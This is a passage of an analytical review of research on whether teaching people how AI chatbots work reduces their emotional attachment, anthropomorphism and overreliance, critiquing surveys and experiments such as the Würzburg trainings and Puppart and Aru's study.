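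The findings may be better evidence about who tries a companion than about who forms a lasting bond with one. Consoling someone seems to require human qualities, so people who know less about AI may be more willing to let it try. *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers by the same researchers, lists "empathetic care" among the abilities that people may find extraordinary. But initial awe is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting bond. The engineer who fell for Charlotte, for example, had previously looked down on chatbots.

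### Attachment and trust among regular users

Zhang and Sreepada (2026) measured emotional attachment directly in *Seeking With Sentiment*. In July and August 2025 they surveyed 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Respondents placed themselves on four seven-point scales, such as one from "no emotional bond" to "strong emotional bond". The average was 2.7, well below the midpoint. Respondents also rated their own AI literacy, their trust in AI and how often they asked it for four types of information.

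More attached users trusted AI more. After adjustment for the other measures, a user one standard deviation above average in attachment was about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in trust (standardized coefficient 0.26). More attached users also asked AI for more information, with coefficients of 0.30 for personal advice, 0.21 for politics, 0.13 for health and 0.09 for science.

The coefficient for self-rated literacy and trust was also 0.26, so users who thought they knew more about AI tended to trust it more. This doesn't show that they trusted it too much, because Zhang and Sreepada asked whether people found AI's information trustworthy, not whether they accepted wrong answers. Skilled users may also get better answers and so have good reason to trust them.

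Literacy slightly weakened the link between attachment and trust. Among users whose self-rated literacy was one standard deviation below average, each extra point of attachment went with 0.35 points more trust. Among those one standard deviation above average, it went with 0.27 points more. Zhang and Sreepada write that more literate users tended to have high or low trust regardless of emotional factors. This overstates the effect, because the link was still more than three-quarters as strong in the more literate group as in the less literate one.

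For health and political information, literacy had the opposite effect. Leaving aside the path through trust, each extra point of attachment went with a 0.16-point increase in health questions among highly literate users and a 0.05-point increase among the least literate, which was too small to distinguish from zero. For political questions, the increases were 0.25 points among highly literate users and 0.13 among the least literate. Users who were both attached and confident in their knowledge were therefore especially inclined to take medical and political questions to AI, perhaps because more skilled users find it more useful for complicated subjects.

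Awareness of risk did not weaken the link between attachment and trust either. Zhang and Sreepada expected attachment to affect trust less among people who worried about misinformation and privacy. Instead, an extra point of attachment went with 0.42 points more trust among the most worried and 0.29 among the least worried. The researchers suggest that attachment overrides concern. Alternatively, people who see little risk may trust AI anyway, so attachment adds less to their trust.

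Zhang and Sreepada model attachment as a cause of trust and information seeking, so their regressions do not test the common assumption that literate users are less attached.

### Literacy and dependence

For *Addicted to AI?*, Jiang and Wang (2026) surveyed 565 trainee teachers at Chinese universities who used generative AI. The correlation between self-rated AI literacy and "anthropomorphic attachment", meaning the experience of AI as something like a social partner, was 0.08. This is close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, with a slight tendency towards more attachment among students who rated their literacy highly.

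The figure has several weaknesses. Jiang and Wang measured attachment with only two questions. The students rated their own literacy at 5.8 out of 7 on average, which leaves little room for differences to show. Nearly all the students were in one province, and most were in their first year.

The study's main outcome was dependence, which meant turning to AI first, struggling to work without it and accepting its answers unchecked. Students with higher self-rated literacy were slightly less dependent. The correlation was −0.14, so literacy accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence between students. Impulsivity and anthropomorphic attachment were much more strongly correlated with dependence, at 0.58 and 0.45.

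Jiang and Wang argue that the simple correlation, −0.14, understates how much AI literacy protects against dependence. More literate students also trusted AI more and had more friends who used it, and both were associated with greater dependence. When the researchers adjusted for these and other factors, the coefficient for literacy was stronger, at −0.19. But if confidence in one's own AI skill leads to more trust, adjusting for trust leaves out a harmful effect of literacy. The simple correlation may therefore be a better guide to what would happen if students became more confident about AI.

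The researchers also interviewed five students. One first-year student insisted on writing whatever they could alone, "or my mind atrophies", but still handed a lot of work to AI and felt guilty about it.

AI literacy may affect why people depend on AI more than how much they do. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* describes a survey in which students who depended more on AI were more likely to use it for escape, company or entertainment. These links were weaker among students who rated their AI literacy highly, but the link between dependence and practical use was no weaker. These students' dependence may be less emotional, or they may be less willing to admit to using AI for company.

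A German study found a clear result in the opposite direction. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 868 adults talk to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Before the chat, participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI, their AI literacy and their use of AI, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index of "AI competence". Each extra point on this index was associated with 0.34 points more on a parasocial interaction questionnaire and 0.48 points more trust.

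This is weaker evidence against the common assumption than it looks, because a third of the index measures attitudes to AI. People who like AI will probably like a particular chatbot too, even if they understand little about how it works.

The study also provides more direct evidence on whether competence protects people from the effects of a warm design. Half of the participants talked to "Kai", a chatbot with a human avatar and a warm manner, and half to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and wrote concisely. Kai's users scored 0.54 points higher on parasocial interaction, and the difference was almost the same at every level of competence. If competence helped people resist a warm design, Kai should have had less effect on the more competent participants. However, each participant had only one short conversation, and the index does not measure influence knowledge.

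Findings about dependence are hard to extend to companion chatbots. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' scores on dependence scales did not match their own views of whether they were dependent. Very few of them used chatbots for companionship, yet the scales include statements about feeling "uneasy, anxious, or upset" without one. Such statements can fail to separate functional from emotional dependence. There is also little research on emotional dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, lists six studies that focused on psychological and emotional dependence, only one of which dealt with technical savviness.

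### Beliefs about machine minds

It is commonly assumed that knowledge weakens a bond with a chatbot by removing the belief that it has a mind. Some evidence suggests that the belief and the bond are connected. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited passers-by at places such as fairs and a museum to talk to a Replika companion for 15 minutes. People who already credited AI with more capacity to feel were more likely to see the companion as someone they could feel in tune with. Those who credited it with more capacity to think and plan were more likely to think it could inspire or improve them. These were first impressions of a companion's potential, which people can hold without becoming attached.

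It is less clear that people who know AI better are less likely to believe it has experiences. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked people in the US whether ChatGPT could have experiences. Only a third ruled this out completely, and those who used ChatGPT more credited it with a greater capacity for experience. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites this result and describes it as an increase with familiarity.

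As with Heyselaar's students, familiarity does not imply technical understanding. Causation could also run the other way if people who sense a mind in ChatGPT enjoy using it more. Still, the result is some evidence against her forecast that chatbots will stop seeming like social actors.

The headline of the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Is AI conscious? Most people say yes*, exaggerates the result, because people who allowed that AI might be conscious did not necessarily believe that it was. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed about 410 people 13 months after the first survey. Of these, 43% ruled out consciousness completely, and the median answer was 6 on a scale that went up to 100. The public may have become more sceptical as it grew familiar with chatbots, but the two surveys are not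 strictly comparable because the second included a task in which people took advice from ChatGPT.

In that task, Colombatto and colleagues found that people who credited ChatGPT with more consciousness took its advice slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.10. The correlation was barely statistically significant, so the true value may be zero. If the link is real, a lesson that convinced users that ChatGPT feels nothing would not make them rely on it less.

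In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) compared the beliefs of 582 AI researchers, who know much more about AI, with those of 825 US adults. In May 2024 they asked how likely it was that some AI system had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel from its own point of view. The table gives the median answers.

| Date | AI researchers | US public |
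|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 1% | 5% |
| **2034** | 25% | 30% |
| **2100** | 70% | 60% |

Overall, the forecasts of researchers and the public did not differ significantly. Researchers gave lower estimates for existing systems, but their mean was 12%, far above their median, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The median researcher put the chance that no AI system would ever have experiences at 10%, compared with 25% for the public.

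The groups differed more about which abilities would require an AI system to have subjective experience. Most of the public thought AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the abilities on the list. A member of the public who finds a chatbot as consoling as a therapist may therefore conclude that it feels something, but a researcher with the same experience would have less reason to.

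Expertise seems to weaken one argument that machines have minds, but it does not settle whether they do. A user who learned everything the researchers know might become less sure that her chatbot has feelings today and more open to the idea that a later version will. If she had always assumed that a machine could never feel anything, learning more could make her think it is more likely than she had believed.

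Experts on consciousness also disagree. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that "the experts do not know" whether AI systems are or will soon be conscious. He notes that Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, suggested with two colleagues in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few adjustments. A teacher can show students that a chatbot would produce the words "I missed you" whether or not it felt anything, but can't promise that explaining how language models work will show that they aren't conscious.

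### How loneliness could create a correlation

If a survey found that people who knew more about AI were less attached to chatbots, the reason might be loneliness rather than knowledge. *Loneliness to consumption intention* cites research in which lonelier audiences relied more on parasocial relationships. Lonely people may also know less about AI, for example because they have fewer colleagues and friends to discuss it with.

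Here is an invented survey of 1,000 chatbot users. Half of them are lonely, and half do well on a test of AI literacy.

| | High literacy | Low literacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Lonely** | 20 of 100 attached (20%) | 80 of 400 attached (20%) |
| **Not lonely** | 20 of 400 attached (5%) | 5 of 100 attached (5%) |
| **All users** | 40 of 500 attached (8%) | 85 of 500 attached (17%) |

Among lonely users, 20% are attached whether they know much or little about how language models work, and among the rest 5% are, again regardless of knowledge. In the bottom row, attachment is about twice as common among people with low literacy only because most of them are lonely. If a charity taught all 500 of them how language models work, it should expect 85 to be attached afterwards, the same number as before.

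Age could distort the results in the opposite direction. If young adults both know more about AI and use companion apps more, a survey of all ages could make knowledge look harmful or hide a real benefit. The distortion depends on the sample. Among the online workers whom Tully and colleagues asked about past use, age had almost no relation to test scores.

Researchers can deal with such problems by comparing similar people, as in the rows of the table, but they can only match people on characteristics they have measured. Zhang and Sreepada adjusted for age, gender, race, education, income and political views. Jiang and Wang adjusted for impulsivity and for anxiety about AI. Neither pair adjusted for loneliness, which is a cause of anthropomorphism according to the three-factor theory.

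### Which came first

Attachment may also affect knowledge, since many users probably learn to maintain a companion only after becoming attached to it. They could truthfully agree that they know how to choose and use AI products, so they should score well on a self-rated literacy scale. A fact test would probably capture less of this knowledge, because knowing how to restore a companion's personality does not help with a question about regulation. This may be one reason surveys that use self-ratings tend to find that people with higher literacy also report more trust and warmth.

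Such learning can hide a protective effect. If a course on language models would make users a little less attached, but attached users learn a lot about AI on their own, a survey taken at one moment would mix the two effects and might find no correlation. Jiang and Wang's near-zero figure is compatible with this, and also with knowledge having no effect.

Attachment could just as well reduce knowledge. If some users would rather not know how their companion works, as the psychoanalytic writers suggest, they may avoid articles that explain it. Attached users would then know less than others, and in a survey it would look as if ignorance had caused their attachment.

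The way participants are selected can also create a link between knowledge and attachment. Zhang and Sreepada surveyed only people who used AI at least twice a week. If knowledge makes people use AI less, as Tully and colleagues found, and attachment makes them use it more, many knowledgeable people without an attachment will not use AI often enough to qualify. Those who remain will be attached more often than knowledgeable people in general, even if knowledge and attachment are unrelated in the population. The twice-a-week minimum ensured that respondents had enough experience to report on, but it makes comparisons between more and less literate users harder to interpret.

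Following the same people over time would help show whether AI literacy affects attachment or attachment affects literacy. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes a study of adolescents that tested whether mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, or dependence predicted later problems. Researchers could do the same with literacy by measuring knowledge and attachment before people first open a companion app and every few months afterward. If early knowledge protects people from attachment, those with high literacy scores at the start should be less attached a year later than equally lonely people with low scores. If attachment leads people to learn more, the users who become attached should improve most on the literacy test.

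## Experiments that teach people how the system works and measure how human it seems

Experiments avoid some of the problems that make these surveys hard to interpret, because the researchers decide who is taught how the system works. Several teams have taught people about language models or voice assistants and then asked how human-like the systems seemed. They have measured whether people see a mind in the system much more often than whether they feel attached to it, so we also need to know whether people who see less of a mind in a chatbot become less attached to it.

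### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The videos shared a narrator and a basic account of how models learn from large amounts of text, but their central parts differed.

The machine video explained next-word prediction by describing how a model uses the earlier words in "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." as clues to reach a continuation such as "beach" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video said that talking to a model was like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". It showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a box.

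In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of these videos or no video. They had screened out people who worked in or had studied computer science, and people who claimed more than basic knowledge of AI. Participants then rated how capable language models were of 40 things, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly).

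People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for the other three groups combined. They rated cognitive capacities such as reasoning higher (5.00 against 4.47), as well as the capacities that the researchers called emotional, including self-awareness and free will (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities stayed close to 1 whatever people had watched. The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the difference remained when Chen and colleagues left those five out, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

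The machine video comes closest to the kind of lesson that people commonly assume would reduce attachment. It briefly explained, in broadly correct terms, how the models work to people who knew little about them. Yet its viewers did not rate the models' mental capacities reliably lower than people who watched no video did, whose average rating was 2.44.

The machine video made people feel more positive about language models. On a scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, its viewers averaged 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who watched no video. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. Feeling positive about a technology is very different from being attached to a chatbot, but if explanations put people off, we would expect the viewers to have felt less positive than people who watched no video.

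The companion video, which described a model as a caring friend, made the model seem to have more of a mind but did not make people trust its answers more. People who had watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than people who had watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31).

### Why the explanation did not lower the ratings

The emotional ratings had little room to fall, because hardly anyone believed that language models have these capacities, or at least hardly anyone admitted it on the questionnaire. People who had not watched the companion video gave an average rating of 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. The average could have dropped by only about 0.6, even if the machine video had convinced every viewer that language models have none of these capacities.

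This does not explain the cognitive ratings, which were well above the bottom of the scale. But people have no reason to lower some of those ratings after learning about next-word prediction. For example, one of the capacities was "doing computations", and the video shows a model doing computations.

The script may also have undermined its message by comparing language models to people. Viewers were asked how they would complete the sentence about summer, then told that they had perhaps "paid attention" to certain words and that attention in language models "works similarly". The script also used the term "context understanding" for one stage of the process. Capraro fears that students will draw this kind of parallel.

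An explanation can avoid anthropomorphic language. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment with briefing texts, replaces the statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" with one about "the mechanisms behind them". A machine video edited in the same way would be a better test of whether people who learn how the system works are less likely to think it has a mind.

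The participants were also very unlike companion users. About 79% had never heard of Replika, and none used it more than twice a week. A user who believes that her companion misses her would start with higher ratings, so the machine video could lower them more, but she would also have more reason to reject the video.

The companion video's result is in a way more worrying, because companies already describe their products like this. Chen and colleagues quote Replika's website, which advertises "The AI companion who cares". If such claims lead people to attribute more of a mind to AI, and a short explanation does not reduce this, restricting the claims might achieve more than teaching people how the system works. However, participants gave their ratings straight after watching a single video, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted or what happens when people hear both messages.

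### What the machine video did for reliance

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, using ten of the 40 capacities. The companion video raised the ratings again. This time participants also answered eight obscure factual questions with the help of prepared answers attributed to "Theta", an invented language model.

Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, one answer included the claims that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, and that licensed companies ran trips.

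Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos did not change this rate overall. They could seldom tell when Theta was wrong, as the researchers intended when choosing the questions. They did respond to contradictions, agreeing with 85% of consistent answers but only 62% of inconsistent ones.

The machine video widened this gap. Its viewers agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones. Knowing that a model produces its text one word at a time may have made them more likely to treat a contradiction as a warning. But they accepted consistent answers about as readily as everyone else, and half of those answers were false. Participants overall answered about 45% of the questions correctly whether or not Theta's answers were consistent, because the inconsistent ones were right just as often.

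Participants who gave language models higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, which suggests that beliefs about cognitive abilities matter for reliance. Chen and colleagues found no such link for emotional ratings, which fits what Colombatto and colleagues found for ChatGPT.

Working with Theta also seemed to lower cognitive ratings. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). The same happened after the tool video. Emotional ratings did not change reliably. Seeing a model contradict itself seems to make people think it less clever but no less capable of feeling. This is a reason to doubt that classroom exercises in catching a chatbot's mistakes will weaken emotional attachment, although Theta was not offering comfort and its emotional ratings were low from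 the start.

### The Würzburg trainings

A five-minute video may be too short. Researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany have developed longer online trainings for users of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The university's publication list includes separate trainings on privacy, handling the device and how the assistants work.

Training in how a voice assistant functions is the closest of these to teaching people its mechanism. According to *Voice based AI systems*, an overview from bidt, the research institute that funded some of this work, understanding how an assistant functions includes knowing how it processes a spoken command step by step, how its algorithms can distort search results, and why it needs training data. In *Empower the user*, Markus, Pfister and colleagues (2024) studied how such training affects people's use of the assistants and their social perception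 of them. They argue that most users understand the assistants only superficially, which leads to misconceptions and risks.

*The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, tested two modules on how assistants influence people, each about 25 minutes long. "The Humanity of Technology" explains why machines seem human. It begins with Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes, introduces the theory that computers are social actors, and warns that people may trust a human-like assistant too much or tell it too much. "Understanding and Avoiding Persuasion" covers the design features that make an assistant seem human, the kinds of people who are most susceptible, including lonely people, and ways to resist. In one exercise, students learn that an assistant can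 prolong a conversation by praising the user and asking questions.

Thirty-six students took the module on humanity, and 34 others took the one on persuasion. Their average age was about 21, most were women, and most rarely used voice assistants. Before and after their module, they filled in the same questionnaires, which used scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings, with effect sizes in brackets. Each effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and is positive if the rating fell.

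| Rating | Humanity module | Persuasion module |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency** (e.g. intelligent, self-reliant) | 3.64 to 3.47 (0.36) | 3.74 to 3.71 (0.06) |
| **Sociability** (e.g. warm, friendly) | 2.68 to 2.58 (0.23) | 2.77 to 2.60 (0.30) |
| **Animacy** (e.g. alive, real) | 2.06 to 2.16 (−0.19) | 2.07 to 1.94 (0.28) |
| **Trust** in handling personal data | 2.29 to 1.96 (0.49) | 2.35 to 1.92 (0.59) |
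| **Willingness to disclose** | 2.38 to 2.19 (0.32) | 2.43 to 2.40 (0.05) |

Trust fell clearly after both modules. The only other change in the table that was significant at the usual 5% level was the fall in agency after the humanity module. Markus and colleagues reported that both modules reduced anthropomorphism because they also counted changes significant at the looser 10% level. In each case the fall was less than a fifth of a point.

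Of these scales, sociability probably comes closest to measuring a bond, because someone who is fond of an assistant would presumably call it warm and likable. Students who had just learned why a friendly voice affects people still rated the voice almost as sociable, as the alief and social-actor theories would predict.

The modules also affected the students' confidence, in opposite ways. After the humanity module, they were less sure that they could avoid being influenced by an assistant (3.00, down from 3.42). Markus and colleagues see this as a possible "aha" moment, and it should reassure anyone who fears that lessons make people overconfident. After the persuasion module, students felt more in control of their privacy (2.42, up from 2.04) but were about as willing as before to tell the assistant personal things. This result should worry critics of safety teaching, because it suggests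 that lessons can make people feel safer without making them act more carefully.

### Why a comparison group matters

Markus and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of a module from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Students who have just read that trusting an assistant is risky can also guess which answers the researchers hope for.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people took a lesson in which they played the part of a language model in training, and 133 people in a control group did a different activity. Those who took the lesson scored more than half a standard deviation higher on AI literacy. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's trust also fell, from 4.91 to 4.54. A before-and-after comparison of the lesson group alone would therefore overstate the lesson's effect on trust.

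Trust fell by 0.43 points among people who learned how models are trained, but it fell nearly as much in the control group, so little of the fall can be attributed to the lesson. The paper suggests that trust fell in both groups because both groups' activities covered the limitations of AI. If so, hearing about AI's limits may reduce trust whether or not people learn how the models work. The falls in the Würzburg students' trust, of 0.33 and 0.43 points on a shorter scale, could likewise be due more to the warnings in the modules than to any understanding of how persuasion works.

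### Teaching the mechanism or the influence

Taken at face value, these studies favour teaching people how language models can influence them over teaching them how the models work. The machine video did not reduce how much people attributed a mind to language models, and it made people feel better about them. The persuasion trainings slightly lowered some ratings of human-likeness and clearly lowered trust.

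This comparison is unfair. The machine video was a fifth as long as a Würzburg module, and its effect was measured against a control group, while the modules' effects were not. The video also covered language models, while the modules covered voice assistants, whose voices are an extra social cue. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar people to equally long lessons on mechanism, influence or an unrelated subject.

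There are still reasons to expect influence to be the better subject to teach. Markus and colleagues suggest that people who learn how assistants process speech may become more patient with their mistakes because they understand the causes. That patience is useful when an assistant fails to start a kitchen timer, but it could also lead a companion user to excuse a forgotten birthday as a memory limit and keep using the companion. An explanation of persuasion is more likely to make the user suspicious. After the humanity module, students were, if anything, slightly less forgiving of the assistants.

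A combined lesson might work better than either alone. Freire and colleagues argue that AI literacy should teach people that fluent, socially appropriate replies are not evidence of understanding or feelings, and should examine the interests behind how companies present their systems. They cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's advice to step back periodically from the conversation and recall how the system works. Reeves and Nass would expect users to find this hard to sustain.

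### The missing trial

None of these experiments measured attachment after the lesson. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that taught people how language models work and then measured their attachment to one. Psychology or education journals may contain such a trial, but for now the common assumption that understanding reduces attachment lacks the most direct kind of evidence for or against it.

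A trial of whether teaching weakens attachment would need participants who already use a companion chatbot, since people who have never used one have no bond to weaken. It would also need to measure closeness directly, right after the lesson and again some weeks later. Without such a trial, the case for teaching depends on showing both that a lesson makes a chatbot seem less human and that this weakens the bond.

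### Whether anthropomorphism drives the bond

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied people who were new to using a companion chatbot daily. They randomly assigned 183 US-based participants from an online panel to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 completed the study.

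Compared with the word games, Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who had wanted company more at the start anthropomorphized Replika more over the three weeks (correlation 0.40). Those who anthropomorphized it more also reported larger effects on their social lives (correlation 0.52), mostly for the better.

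Loneliness was not related to anthropomorphism (0.03), which does not fit the three-factor theory's prediction about people who lack social connection. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that some lonely people have given up on company, so the desire for company matters more than loneliness. They used a cautious statistical method to choose the best predictors of anthropomorphism from 29 candidates. It kept six, which were the desire for company and five beliefs and attitudes about AI that participants had held before they began. This gives some support to teaching, since lessons could in principle change such beliefs.

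Guingrich and Graziano conclude that wanting company makes a chatbot affect people's social lives more strongly, in large part because it leads them to see the chatbot as more human. But they randomized whether people used Replika or played word games, not how human Replika seemed to them. People who enjoyed the chats may have called Replika lifelike and said it helped them, without either opinion causing the other.

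Some people who played word games anthropomorphized them too, and those who did so more reported a bigger effect on their social lives. In the researchers' statistical model, this link was about as strong for word games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). Few players are likely to have formed a friendship with a word game, so some participants may just tend to give higher ratings to whatever they are asked about.

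The researchers judged attachment by whether people carried on once nobody was paying them, rather than with a questionnaire. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied had continued, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. Three weeks with a companion evidently did not create a hard-to-break habit for most people. However, the researchers compared the two groups as a whole and did not report whether the people who saw Replika as most human were the ones who kept using it.

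An experiment by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, did measure attachment. The researchers asked 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot every day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Attachment increased among the daily users, but dependency did not. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like were moderately more attached to it. The argument for teaching people how chatbots work depends on this link, but it is again a correlation, and becoming fond of a chatbot may make it seem more human.

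### Making a chatbot more human-like

Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by changing how human-like a chatbot seems. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,400 people in six countries. Participants chatted with versions of GPT-4o about everyday subjects, and the researchers told all of them that it was a language model.

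The researchers varied the chatbot's appearance and manner of writing as one set of features and its sociability as another. For the first set, the human-like version had a human icon, a name such as Alex, an informal style and uneven pauses. For the second, the more sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. Araujo had combined such cues in an earlier experiment, which Freire and colleagues cite, and so could not tell which mattered. In the new experiment, each set raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and both together raised them by 0.39.

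In a game played for real money, participants entrusted the same amount on average to the most and least human-like versions of the chatbot. If seeing a chatbot as human creates trust, they should have entrusted more to the most human-like version. They wrote longer messages to that version, but mainly because it wrote more itself.

The results for friendship varied by country. Brazilians were more inclined to see the human-like chatbot as a friend. In Japan, users of the version with a human name and style but little warmth were less inclined to see it as a friend than users of the plain version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found these differences in exploratory analyses of smaller groups, so some may be due to chance. Even so, a chatbot can apparently seem more human without everyone growing fonder of it.

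The experiment is a limited test of the common assumption. The conversations were short, and discussing recipes rarely leads to friendship. The researchers also changed what the chatbot wrote, whereas a lesson changes only what the user knows about it. Warm messages can please people whatever they believe about the sender, as the German study of the chatbot Kai suggested.

Lessons may have so little effect because they don't change what people notice about a chatbot, such as how well the conversation flows. In a separate study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

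Yet when the researchers asked directly, 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious. This is hard to reconcile with the very low emotional ratings that Chen and colleagues collected. The difference probably comes partly from the participants and partly from the questions. Chen and colleagues asked Americans about language models in general, without a conversation, while these participants came from ten countries and had just had a friendly chat. "Conscious" can also mean little more than alert. The floor effect in Chen and colleagues' study may not occur everywhere. The chatbot's average rating for human-likeness was 3.29 out of 5 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, where a lesson might have more room to change people's minds.

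Even on generous assumptions, a lesson that reduces attachment only by making the system seem less human would have a small effect. If the lesson lowered anthropomorphism by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of anthropomorphism caused half a standard deviation of attachment, the lesson would reduce attachment by 0.15 standard deviations. A trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, some 20 times as many as took each Würzburg module. A lesson could have a larger effect if it acted on attachment directly, for instance by making a companion's affection look like a sales technique, but measuring how human the companion seems would then miss most of that effect.

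## Experiments on whether teaching reduces overtrust

A lesson on how language models work could make users more careful about believing a chatbot even if it does little to weaken their attachment to it. Overtrust needs a separate test because people can accept a chatbot's mistakes without being attached to it. For example, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, and there is no sign that they were attached to the model.

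Ibrahim and colleagues call overtrust "overreliance" and define it as a behavior rather than a feeling. A user overrelies when she adopts a wrong answer or hands over a decision she should have made herself. A questionnaire about trust can miss this, because people sometimes rely on a system they distrust, for example to save time. A proper test therefore has to give people some wrong answers and record whether they accept them. It also has to include right answers, because someone who rejected every answer would never be misled but would get no use out of the chatbot.

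### Suspicion and discernment

Discernment means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) describes a similar goal, "appropriate reliance", in which people rely on the AI when it is correct and on themselves when it is not.

A lesson can reduce overtrust without improving discernment. In this invented example, a chatbot gives a class 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

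| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No lesson** | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| **Lesson that makes students suspicious** | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| **Lesson that teaches discernment** | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Without a lesson, students make 120 good decisions by accepting 80 right answers and rejecting 40 wrong ones. After the lesson in suspicion, they reject 20 more wrong answers but also 20 more right ones, so the total is still 120. A researcher who measured only overtrust would still call that lesson a success. The lesson in discernment raises the total to 140.

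Suspicion does more harm when the chatbot is usually right. If 180 of the 200 answers were right and students accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, the lesson in suspicion would reduce their good decisions from 152 to 120. Chatbots make fewer mistakes than they did two years ago, so a lesson that only makes people doubt them has become harder to justify. It can still be worthwhile when one wrong answer does great harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine, or when students can easily work out the right answer themselves after rejecting it.

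### A text about how ChatGPT works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson much like what people have in mind when they say users should understand the technology. They randomly assigned 19 of 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read a text about ChatGPT. It explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, described its limitations with screenshots of real errors, and gave advice on using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The full text took an average of 4.3 minutes to read.

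The students then attempted eight maths puzzles meant for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Students decided whether to use the solution, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

Some of the errors were obvious. In one puzzle, four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old. ChatGPT's working included a 6-year-old girl, but 21 of the 36 students still used its answer. In another, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 students accepted this.

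Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the full text accepted 48.7% and the others 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, those who had read it rejected more of the right answers (36.8%, compared with 19.1%), and this difference was statistically significant.

A rough measure of discernment is the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that students accepted. This gap was about 14 percentage points among students who had read the full text (63% versus 49%) and 25 points in the other group. Puppart and Aru did not test this difference, and with so few students it may mean little, but it does not suggest that the text improved discernment.

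The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The two groups differed by 7 points in how many wrong answers they accepted, and Puppart and Aru would have needed about 250 students in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. They acknowledge the need for larger experiments, though they expect any benefit to be small.

They also find it hard to explain why the text made students reject right answers. They argue that a general aversion to ChatGPT should have reduced acceptance of wrong answers too. But students who had read the text did accept wrong answers less often, and in a sample this small, general aversion fits the results well enough.

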